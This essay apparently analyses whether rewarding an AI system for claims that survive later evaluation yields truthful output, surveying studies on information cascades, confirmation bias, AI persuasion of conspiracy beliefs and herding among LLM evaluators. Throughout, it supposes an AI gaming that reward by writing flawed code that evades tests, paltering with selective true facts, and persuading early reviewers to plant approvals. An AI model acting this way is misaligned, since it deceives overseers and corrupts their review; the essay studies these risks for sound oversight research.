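*Fragility of information cascades* reports an experiment in which people with better evidence joined a sequence of guesses. One group of participants had draws that were right two-thirds of the time. Others saw the first group's guesses and had a draw that was right four-fifths of the time. In theory, a cascade contains the evidence of at most two of the weaker draws, so when the better-informed participants' own draw disagreed with the cascade, they had at least as much reason to break it as to follow it. They broke only a third of cascades, and only 15% after five or more identical guesses. When asked for their beliefs, participants reported more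 confidence with each repeated guess.

Following a long cascade could be reasonable for these people. At the rates in Anderson and Holt's data, five identical guesses put the odds at about 5 to 1, which slightly outweighs one good draw at 4 to 1. But a guess that follows the crowd hides the better draw from everyone who comes later. Similarly, an auditor with better tools than any earlier engineer may find a problem, see five approvals, decide that the tool is probably wrong, and approve the change. The record then contains six approvals but not the audit result.

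The clearest test of double counting is an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), which Agranov and colleagues describe. In one version, participants moved one at a time. In the other, four people moved at once in each period, and each saw only the reports from earlier periods. This small change makes the reports much harder to combine correctly.

For example, suppose four engineers examine the password change on Monday. Three find it sound and one finds a problem, so they record three scores of +1 and one of −1, a total of +2. On Tuesday, four more engineers read these scores and examine the change themselves, and all four find a problem. Each adds −1 to Monday's total and records a score of +1. On Wednesday, a manager adds up all eight scores and gets +6, which looks like strong support. But five of the eight engineers found a problem, so the correct total is −2.

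Monday's evidence appears five times in the manager's sum, once by itself and once in each of Tuesday's scores. To count it only once, the manager has to add up Tuesday's scores and subtract Monday's total three times, which gives 4 − 6 = −2. A given set of Tuesday scores is therefore less favourable when Monday's results were better. When people moved one at a time, nobody had to subtract anything, because the latest report could already include all the earlier ones.

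Participants rarely made this correction. When they judged four at a time, they would have done much better on average by using only their own evidence. Someone reading the verdicts of a panel of later evaluators faces the same problem if the evaluators all read the same first review.

### How the two errors affect a surviving verdict

A verdict that survives later evaluation is more informative when evaluators overweight their own evidence, but it is harder to overturn when they double count the evidence behind earlier verdicts. An evaluator can make both mistakes, and the number of earlier verdicts then determines which one matters more.

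The engineers who examine the password change in turn are each right 70% of the time. Suppose each engineer counts their own examination as two and a half, close to the estimate by Goeree and colleagues, and wrongly treats every earlier verdict as independent. If Ann and Ben have approved the change and Carol finds a problem, she rejects it because she trusts her own result more than their two approvals. A rational Carol would approve it anyway. If Carol instead finds no problem and approves, Dan sees three approvals and approves too, whatever he finds.

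The cascade now starts when one side leads by three instead of two. This affects both the evidence and the reward:

| | Rational engineers | Engineers who make both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes that end up approved | 15.5% | 7.3% |
| Flawed changes accepted by Ann that no later engineer rejects | 30% | 9% |
| Sound changes accepted by Ann that no later engineer rejects | 70% | 49% |

When engineers are rational, surviving any number of later verdicts provides as much evidence as one independent check. Here it provides as much as two, because Ben and Carol both report what they found. However, about half of the sound changes Ann accepts receive no reward under the survival formula, up from 30%.

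After Dan, double counting becomes the main problem. By the tenth approval, the evidence still justifies only about 93% confidence that the change is sound, but engineers who treat all ten approvals as independent will be almost certain, and a new test that reveals a problem will barely change their minds. If the developer uses the closeness formula, the AI system gets the highest reward by predicting the engineers' inflated confidence.

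### When the evidence is public too

Showing people earlier verdicts can help even if the verdicts contain no new evidence. Agranov and colleagues asked groups of eight to guess the majority colour of the balls in an urn over 20 rounds. Six of the ten balls were that colour, and each participant got a new draw every round. In one version, everyone could see all the draws, and in another they could also see everyone's past guesses. The experiment had 606 participants across all versions.

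Participants who saw other people's guesses were right 5% more often than those who saw only the draws. Rational participants would have ignored the guesses and counted the balls, so the two versions should have given the same results. Most of the difference came from rounds in which the two colours were nearly level. In those rounds, participants who saw the guesses chose the colour that was ahead 79% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw only the draws. When one colour was clearly ahead, seeing the guesses had almost no effect.

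The guesses helped because people are bad at adding up evidence. A participant who has miscounted 80 balls can learn from seven others who have counted the same balls. Both low and high scorers on a short intelligence test benefited. Among the low scorers, those who relied more on others when the count was close were right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. For the high scorers, the figures were 91% and 81%.

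This is a reason not to always hide earlier verdicts from later evaluators. An engineer working through a large body of test results might do better after seeing how colleagues interpreted them. But when people could see one another's guesses, agreement increased more than accuracy. The majority in each group was 10% larger, while correct guesses rose by only 5%. A developer who measured only agreement would overestimate the improvement in accuracy.

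In other versions, participants saw only their own draws. Those who also saw other people's guesses were right 5.3% more often in the early rounds, and 9.6% more often in the later ones, than people who worked alone. However, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When everyone could see the draws as well, groups of eight were right 10% more often than groups of four. A developer who recruits eight later evaluators instead of four may therefore gain nothing if the evaluators share only a yes or a no, without the evidence behind it.

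The benefit of seeing others' guesses may depend on having a large enough group. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) ran a similar repeated game with pairs and found no significant effect on accuracy. These games also supplied new draws in every round, whereas the evidence about a piece of code may not grow between reviews.

### Songs and planted votes

Outside the urn game, the best-known experiment on social influence is the Music Lab study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006). In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalyse the Music Lab data as a benchmark for their own version of the experiment with AI models.

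Participants could listen to any of 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. On average they listened to about four. The researchers divided participants into separate groups that all started with no downloads. In each of two experiments, eight groups could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, while a ninth group saw no counts. The researchers used downloads in the ninth group to measure each song's independent appeal. The first experiment arranged the songs in a random grid, and the second listed them by popularity.

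Early popularity led to more popularity. Success was more unequal in the groups that saw the counts, and it was harder to predict, since a song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. With that ordering, the choices of the first 30 people predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, while the reverse was true when the songs were in a random grid. A code-review tool that sorts changes by number of approvals would give early verdicts the same advantage that the ranked list gave early choices.

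These advantages tended to fade. Salganik and Watts reported in 2008 that songs with high appeal eventually recovered from a poor start. In 2022, van de Rijt split each group's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the group that saw no download counts. The later half matched that independent ranking more closely. Total downloads change more slowly because they still include the early choices. A reward based on recent verdicts would therefore reflect this kind of correction sooner than one based on all verdicts.

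However, independent appeal is only what people choose when they cannot see others' choices. There may be no better standard for songs, but people's independent judgement of an argument can be false. If most people would believe a misleading security argument when they read it on their own, a group that drifts back towards independent judgement moves back towards believing the argument.

Muchnik and colleagues (2013) found that a single arbitrary positive rating led to herding in later ratings. Van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave people small, arbitrary early advantages in several settings, and these led to further success. In an experiment by Macy and colleagues (2019), chance differences in early choices led political partisans to take one side of a policy issue in some trials and the opposite side in others. Later analyses of some of these studies again found that cascades tended to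 correct themselves.

The first approval of a code change could have the same influence as a planted vote. Everyone who opens the change afterwards sees that approval, which may come from a hurried engineer whom the AI system has just persuaded.

### From urns to arguments

Many of these experiments used students, but experts also follow others when they shouldn't. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals. They also cite evidence that patients refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

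The differences between judging urns and judging arguments matter more than who takes part. Participants know that the ball they draw indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and that the same is true of everyone else's. An engineer rarely knows how many flaws their own review would miss, let alone a colleague's. The laboratory results therefore provide little evidence about how much an engineer would trust their own review over a colleague's approval.

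Participants also earn money for being right, and they learn the answer within minutes. The later engineers might never find out whether the password check was safe. If objecting causes them trouble, such as an argument with a colleague or a delayed release, they may follow earlier approvals more readily than the students did.

Above all, nobody in the urn game chooses which balls the participants draw. Wrong cascades break more often than correct ones because more people draw balls that contradict them. An AI system rewarded for lasting agreement has a reason to remove this difference. It could write code with a flaw that the usual tests miss, or an argument that explains away the warning signs in advance. The engineers would then find as few problems in the flawed code as in sound code, so it would survive just as often, even if each of them trusted their own examination completely.

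## How people revise a belief when they examine it again

A later evaluator may be the same person as the first. Suppose the engineer who approved the password change in March reviews it again in September. The engineer already has an opinion, may remember the AI system's argument, and can do anything from attacking the code with new tools to repeating the old answer. The second review helps a durability reward only if it makes people more likely to abandon a false belief than a true one.

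### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The closest test comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions with two possible answers, spread over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, so few people could answer from memory. Each question had four steps:

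1. The participant gave a probability for each answer.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and its reasons. The researchers had said only that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong. In fact, 36 of its 48 answers were right.
3. The participant gave a new probability.
4. The participant spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

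Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The questions didn't help, since people who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants, who each did up to 16 hours of research, were on average no more accurate than if they had accepted all of its answers.

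The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. But between their first and last probability estimates, the odds they gave to the answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. Their final confidence was therefore some evidence of whether the answer was right.

The researchers measured confidence in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In this study, the log odds people gave to false claims rose on average. This is a mistake, because if people interpret informative evidence correctly, the log odds they give to a false claim fall on average. For example, suppose an engineer checks a flawed change with a test that is right 70% of the time. A favourable result raises the log odds that the change is safe by 0.85, and an unfavourable result lowers them by 0.85. Since 70% of the results are unfavourable,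 the log odds fall by 0.34 on average.

The participants may have misread what they found, or what they found may have been misleading. GPT-4 learned from text much like the text that a web search returns, so the web may tend to mislead everybody on the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong. A small comparison group suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in the extended version, also called *Confirmation bias*, that ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. Their average was also 73%, but their scores varied far more. One of them got 43 of the 48 questions right, and so must have correctly answered at least seven of the twelve that GPT-4 got wrong. This person and one other did better than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people this is only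 a hint, but seeing the AI's answer seems to have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

Participants' explanations show how a search can strengthen belief in a wrong answer. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another could not follow the legal material and sided with the AI because they thought it was usually correct.

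Failing to find a contradiction is a strong reason for more confidence only if the search had a good chance of exposing a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never contradicts a right answer. If 20 minutes of searching would expose a wrong answer half the time, finding nothing raises the probability to 86%. If it would do so only one time in ten, the probability rises to 77%. Participants seem to have treated their searches as thorough even when those searches had little chance of exposing an error.

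The research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help reviewers were also a poor guide to its errors. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions for its twelve wrong answers would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. An AI system that can't identify its own errors can direct reviewers to parts of its answer that are already correct.

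Participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research, even when they could earn more for answering correctly. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 per question whether they were right or wrong. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions.

A verdict from such an evaluator might add little evidence that an answer is right. Suppose participants accepted 90% of GPT-4's right answers. Since they were right 74% of the time overall, they would have rejected only 26% of its wrong ones. An answer they accepted after their research would have a 78% chance of being right, compared with 75% before anybody checked it. A durability reward would go to nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers.

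#### Hearing both sides first

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed four questions each with the older GPT-3.5. Before the conversation, half of them read an argument by the model for each answer. These people moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were right more often when it was wrong. Overall, they scored 73% and the other half scored 69%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups scored below the model itself, which got 75%.

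Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally preferred the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, combined information from several lines of questioning, or both. The model's errors would have been much harder to detect if its answers had been consistent.

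Examining a question for longer does not always lead to a better answer. The team reanalysed 399 attempts from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered factual questions with an AI model's help. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors. But a developer who judges reviews by their length could end up trusting those in which the engineer was most confused.

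Most of these participants knew nothing about the subjects, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when experts do the judging. An engineer reviewing a password check can also test it by running the code, but nobody can test an answer about hearsay that way. The results apply better to an engineer from another team who knows that the AI system is usually right and looks for a reason to doubt it.

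### Corrections after an AI has misled someone

The freelancers had to find the AI's mistakes by themselves. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) supplied the challenge instead. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model then argued either for or against it. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

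Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and instructed it that it could lie and invent evidence. The 1,092 participants initially rated their belief at an average of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant.

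When people re-examine a claim by listening to a skilled advocate for the other side, a true belief may weaken about as easily as a false one. But arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing changes this large, but they noticed the pattern only after the experiment and call for more research.

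Participants whom the model had encouraged to believe the theory then received a correction, which cut their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, which used the standard GPT-4o, the correction cut belief by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level.

The false belief collapsed as soon as someone challenged it, but this supports a durability reward less than it seems to, because participants had a lot of help. The researchers first warned them on screen that the AI might have misled them, and had them answer questions to show they understood that some of its statements were false. A second AI model, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. An engineer who returns to the password change in September gets no such warning and has to do the hard part, noticing that something is wrong, without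 help.

The warning alone cannot easily explain why belief fell below its starting level, because someone who disregarded everything the first model had said should only return to that level. Participants may have learned something from the correction itself, or inferred that a theory supported with invented evidence probably has little else in its favour. They may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the purpose of the correction was obvious.

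Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rebuttal's content and not only to its source. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 participants in which debunking worked equally well whether the researchers labelled the source as an AI or as a human expert. However, neither label included a warning that an earlier source had deceived the participants. To isolate the effect of such a warning, researchers would have to give some people only the warning and others only the rebuttal.

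True beliefs would also have to be challenged as hard as false ones. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's false statements both for people it had argued with in favor of a conspiracy theory and for people it had argued with against one. They report that the effect of debunking survived, which is consistent with accurate beliefs holding up better. But a model arguing against a false theory makes fewer false statements, so the debunking group had less to correct. A skilled opponent trying to restore belief in the conspiracy theory would have been a harder test.

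#### Accuracy and persuasiveness

The researchers also looked at how far the AI's power to mislead depended on false statements. In Study 3, they told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was on. Another AI model checked its claims against the web:

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief | False claims when arguing against it | Fall in belief |
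|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 11.8% | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 4.5% | 12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 4.0% | 11.0 |

The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. A later evaluator who checks the individual statements in an argument may therefore separate true conclusions from false ones better than one who weighs the case as a whole.

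Checking whether statements are true doesn't always protect people, because a model can mislead them with true statements. It can pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the study. An argument for the password change could list twenty tests that the code really passed and not mention that none of them tried an empty password.

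In politics too, methods that made AI models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and certain instructions up to 27%. The models persuaded people mainly by packing their messages with information, which a reader cannot check during a short conversation.

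#### Too much movement

One participant in Study 2 gave a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The estimate rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10% after the correction.

Augenblick and Rabin's test of rational belief updating shows how extreme this is. The squared changes in the participant's belief add up to 0.50² + 0.89², or 1.04, while their uncertainty fell by only 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. If people update rationally, the two amounts should match on average, but here the first is more than six times the second. If someone's 99% beliefs are as reliable as they think, no more than about one in ninety should ever fall to 10% or lower.

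The researchers chose this person as an illustration, but the averages show a similar pattern. Someone who started at 55 and moved by exactly the average amounts in Study 1 would go up to about 69, then down to about 49. Their movement would be 0.055, and they would end slightly more uncertain than they started.

The test cannot show which of the two changes in belief was the mistake. In this case it was the first, because the theory was almost certainly false and some of the evidence was invented. It is a little unfair to call the participants irrational, because the researchers deceived them in a way that people seldom encounter when they ask a chatbot a question. Still, a developer who based a reward on the average participant's belief would record agreement after the first conversation and disagreement after the second.

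### The order of the evidence

The correction also had the advantage of coming last. A rational person would reach the same belief from two independent pieces of evidence in either order, but people often don't. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, explained this with a model in which people adjust their current belief a little at a time. Unfavourable evidence removes a fraction of the belief they hold, while favourable evidence closes a fraction of the gap between that belief and certainty.

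Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the password change is safe, then hears a good argument for it and an equally good objection. Let the fraction be one half in both cases:

- If the argument comes first, belief rises from 50% to 75%. The objection then removes half of that, leaving 37.5%.
- If the objection comes first, belief falls from 50% to 25%. The argument then closes half of the gap to 100%, which gives 62.5%.

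The engineer rejects the change in one case and accepts it in the other, even though the evidence is the same. The second item of evidence has more room to shift the belief, so the model predicts that the latest evidence counts most when people revise their belief after each item. When people give a single judgement at the end of a long series of simple items, the model predicts that the first items count most.

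Under a durability reward, a party that can add something just before the reward date has an advantage unrelated to truth. An AI system that may answer each objection always has this advantage, and an auditor has it if the audit report comes out the day before the deadline.

In the freelancer study, participants read GPT-4's answer before doing their own research, yet they agreed with it more afterwards. Hogarth and Einhorn's model takes the evidence as given, but the freelancers chose what to search for, and the answer they had just read probably influenced that choice. An early argument can therefore affect which evidence people find later, even after its direct influence has faded.

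### Claims that outlive their correction

People can accept a correction and still use the information it withdrew. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet where the fire started. A later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants could recall this correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as its thick smoke.

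The effect was weaker when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. Without one, people used the withdrawn claim to fill the gap in the story. This may be one reason the corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked so well. The second AI model called the theory about spraying false and also gave condensation as the explanation for the trails people see behind aircraft.

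Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of the continued influence of misinformation and found that, on average, a small effect remained after correction. Corrections worked less well when the original source had been credible, when people had heard the claim several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions are likely under a durability reward, because the AI system is usually right, each evaluator may reread the same argument, and the process includes a deliberate delay of months. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the correction followed within minutes.

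The usual way of recording verdicts can miss the influence a false claim still has after people reject it. Johnson and Seifert found this influence by asking people to reason about the fire. A direct question about the closet would have made the correction look more successful. Similarly, an engineer may withdraw approval of the password change after a colleague finds the flaw, then design the account-recovery page as though the password check were sound. The record would include the withdrawn approval but not the engineer's continued reliance on the false claim.

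A false objection can linger too. If a faulty scanner reports a security flaw in safe code, some engineers may stay wary of it after the vendor withdraws the report and may reject the code at the next review. So continued influence favours whichever claim people absorbed first, which can as easily be a false alarm as a mistaken approval.

### How long persuasion lasts when nobody challenges it

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. In the first of two main studies, their belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that talked to the model about something else.

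The researchers asked for the rating again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants did not return, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The conversations also shifted the beliefs of people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but by less.

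These results suggest that settled beliefs can respond to evidence. An engineer who has trusted a piece of code for years might well change their mind if someone addressed their actual reasons for trusting it. But a yes-or-no verdict would have missed most of the change, because only 27% of participants fell below the midpoint of the scale. The other 73% would still have counted as agreeing with a conspiracy theory they now doubted more.

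Political persuasion has faded faster. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. This difference doesn't show that accurate persuasion lasts longer than other persuasion, because political positions are mostly not true or false, the two projects recruited different people, and the conspiracy conversations addressed each person's own reasons.

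What a developer would most like to know is how long a false belief lasts after an AI system has talked someone into it. The conspiracy experiments can't answer this, because the researchers had a duty to correct participants before they left. They therefore measured lasting belief mostly for accurate persuasion, and strong challenges mostly for false persuasion:

| What the AI persuaded people of | With no organised challenge | After a challenge |
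|---|---|---|
| Doubts about a conspiracy theory | No significant change in two months | Effect survived correction of the AI's false claims |
| A conspiracy theory | Not measured, because the correction was immediate | Belief fell below its starting level |
| A political position | 36% to 42% of the effect left after a month | Not tested |

A durability reward works only if false beliefs don't last as long as true ones under the same conditions. No row of the table makes this comparison.

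### Going unexamined and surviving a challenge

At the two-month follow-up, people rated their belief on a slider again. Nobody presented them with the best case for the other side, so their stable answers show that the new belief had not faded, but not that it could withstand counterarguments. Some participants may have met contrary arguments in daily life, but the researchers did not control this.

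A developer's records may not show whether an engineer checked a belief again or only remembered it. When an engineer confirms in September that the password change is safe, they may have tried again to break in, or they may have spent five seconds recalling their verdict from March. In the second case, they would have said the same about flawed code, so the new verdict adds no evidence.

To see how quickly the evidence disappears, suppose half of all changes are sound. A real examination wrongly rejects sound code 10% of the time and catches a flaw 40% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't examine the code always confirms the earlier approval. The developer requires three later approvals, and each later verdict has the same independent chance of coming from a real examination:

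| Chance that a verdict comes from a real examination | Changes that receive the survival reward | Chance that a rewarded change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 77% |
| 50% | 68% | 63% |
| 25% | 83% | 56% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

As evaluators stop examining the arguments, the average reward rises but no longer depends on whether the arguments are true. A chart of approvals over time would show this problem as steady improvement.

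The freelancers don't fit neatly into any row of this table. They did real work, wrote up their reasons and recorded their screens, so a developer auditing the process would have seen a genuine examination each time. Yet many of them spent the time looking for reasons to agree. Proof that an evaluator worked on a claim is therefore weaker than proof that they would have caught an error. To test whether evaluators catch errors, the developer has to give them some claims it already knows are false.

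## AI models as the later evaluators

In a real training run, most of the later evaluators would have to be AI models, because people are too slow. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they chose the better of two answers to a question. Each choice took an average of 7.3 minutes when the answers clearly differed in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. If a developer trained on 100,000 claims and wanted three later verdicts on each, at ten minutes per verdict, the evaluations would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Auditing a password check takes much longer than comparing two chatbot answers.

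AI models are cheap and fast, and they are not obviously less consistent than people, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. Feng and colleagues had judges compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. On hard pairs, the best models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent nearly a quarter of the time. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

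When three engineers review the code over six months, incident reports and new attack tools may appear between their reviews, giving the later engineers evidence the earlier ones lacked. A developer using AI evaluators could collect a hundred later verdicts in an afternoon, but that leaves no time for new evidence to appear. Those verdicts are useful only if the evaluators notice different things and report what they notice.

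### Herding among AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI models in place of listeners. They ran 13 models, each as 12,960 separate agents (168,480 in total). A prompt gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

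For each model, the researchers set up 17 isolated groups. In one group, 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' choices. In eight groups of 720 agents each, agents saw how often earlier agents in their group had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. In the other eight, also of 720 agents each, the list put the most recommended songs first.

Seeing the counts changed every model's recommendations. The researchers measured the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the songs, where p is a song's share of recommendations when agents see the counts and q is its share when they don't. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order and four times when they were ranked.

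Divergence grows faster than the shift in choices. If two songs are equally popular without counts, a 60–40 split with them gives a divergence of 0.020, and an 80–20 split gives 0.193. Nine times the divergence therefore means, very roughly, that choices moved three times as far.

Models that reason before answering did better than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far with random order and 3.2 times as far with ranked lists. GPT-5 nearly matched the human figure for ranked lists, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Across all 13 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to herd less.

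However, the AI agents did not reliably correct themselves. In the human data, later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 groups. Among AI agents, later choices were sometimes closer and sometimes further away, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. The first 30 agents' choices also predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models with ranked lists and for 12 of them with random order. Basing the reward on recent verdicts would have helped with human listeners, but may therefore not help with AI evaluators.

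The experiment differs from judging arguments in several ways. Every group consisted of copies of one model, recommending a song is a matter of taste, and agents got no reward for accuracy. The counts also affected which lyrics agents read, and herding decreased when agents could read 12 songs instead of four. A developer who assigns claims to evaluators would remove the counts' effect on what they read. The comparison with people is also loose because the original participants listened to music and downloaded it. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human study could rule out such differences as the explanation, and that longer sequences might have corrected themselves.

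A developer may be able to predict herding by testing a single evaluator. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how often one small model shared a political post as they varied how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. These measurements predicted how far posts spread through simulated networks of 1,000 copies of the model. Sharing depended on the number of accounts as well as the proportion. The model shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The prompt asked the model to maximise engagement, so these rates wouldn't carry over to judging claims, but a developer could test an evaluator's response to earlier approvals in the same way.

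### Following wrong answers and right ones

Songs have no correct answer, so they can't be used to test whether following others makes a model more or less accurate. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again.

In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six instead gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

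The choice of comparison exaggerates this difference. The right answer already had three votes in the comparison condition, so unanimous correct peers added only three more, while unanimous wrong peers removed all three and gave a wrong answer at least five extra votes. Qu and colleagues add that the peers gave answers without reasons, which may raise doubt without teaching the model anything, and that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The models also varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed the group, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected 5.0%.

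Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the opposite pattern in a larger study, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They told each of 23 open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, that four peers unanimously disagreed with its answer. On all three question sets, the models corrected their wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones for the peers' wrong answer.

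These rates determine how much evidence a later approval provides. Suppose an AI evaluator working alone judges the password change correctly 75% of the time, whether the change is sound or flawed. Its approval then multiplies the odds that the change is sound by 3. Now suppose it first sees four approvals, switches at the rates that Hussain and Nielbo measured, and never changes a verdict that already agrees with them:

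| Questions | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and school subjects (MMLU) | 22.8% | 59.6% | 2.1 |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 54.8% | 70.0% | 1.4 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 94.3% | 1.3 |

At the SimpleQA rates, the evaluator approves 99% of sound changes and 78% of flawed ones, so nearly five of its approvals provide only as much evidence that a change is sound as one approval made without seeing the others.

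Models followed their peers most when they had no way to check the answer. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, wrong peers misled models less often on subjects where the models were more accurate (correlation −0.92). Model size made no significant difference.

#### The cost of standing firm

Telling AI evaluators not to give in can also make them less willing to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions, and every one that significantly helped models keep right answers had this effect. The strongest published method, Reflection, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name. It raised the first share by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 10.7. Qu and colleagues also found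 that a reconsideration step reduced changes both from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong answers to right ones.

Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model in this position has only its own answer and its peers' bare answers to go on. An instruction can make it lean towards one or the other, but can't help it tell which peers are right.

Step-by-step reasoning can help a model keep right answers and correct wrong ones, if the answer is something the model can work out. In MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, reasoning first raised the share of right answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of wrong answers corrected by 9.6 points. In subjects that depend on recall, it had no significant effect on either. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing their other results, though a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.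 A password check resembles the mathematics questions more than a claim about what an attacker did last March does, because an evaluator can work through the check or run it.

Losing openness matters less for a durability reward than for a team of AI agents solving a problem together. The developer wants each verdict to add evidence, and an evaluator that ignores earlier votes provides that. Under the table's assumptions, Reflection would raise the first factor from 2.1 to about 2.4. Openness still helps when an earlier evaluator has found and reported something, such as the empty-password flaw.

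A single correct objection seems to help. When one peer gave the right answer and the rest agreed on a wrong one, models gave up 15.3% of their right MMLU answers instead of 22.8%. Adding a dissenter who was also wrong brought no reliable benefit. Models were less likely to follow wrong peers who expressed certainty, but slightly more likely to follow wrong peers who gave a one-line reason. Responding to reasons is generally sensible, but an AI system that writes persuasive arguments for flawed code could exploit this tendency.

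### Whether larger models herd more

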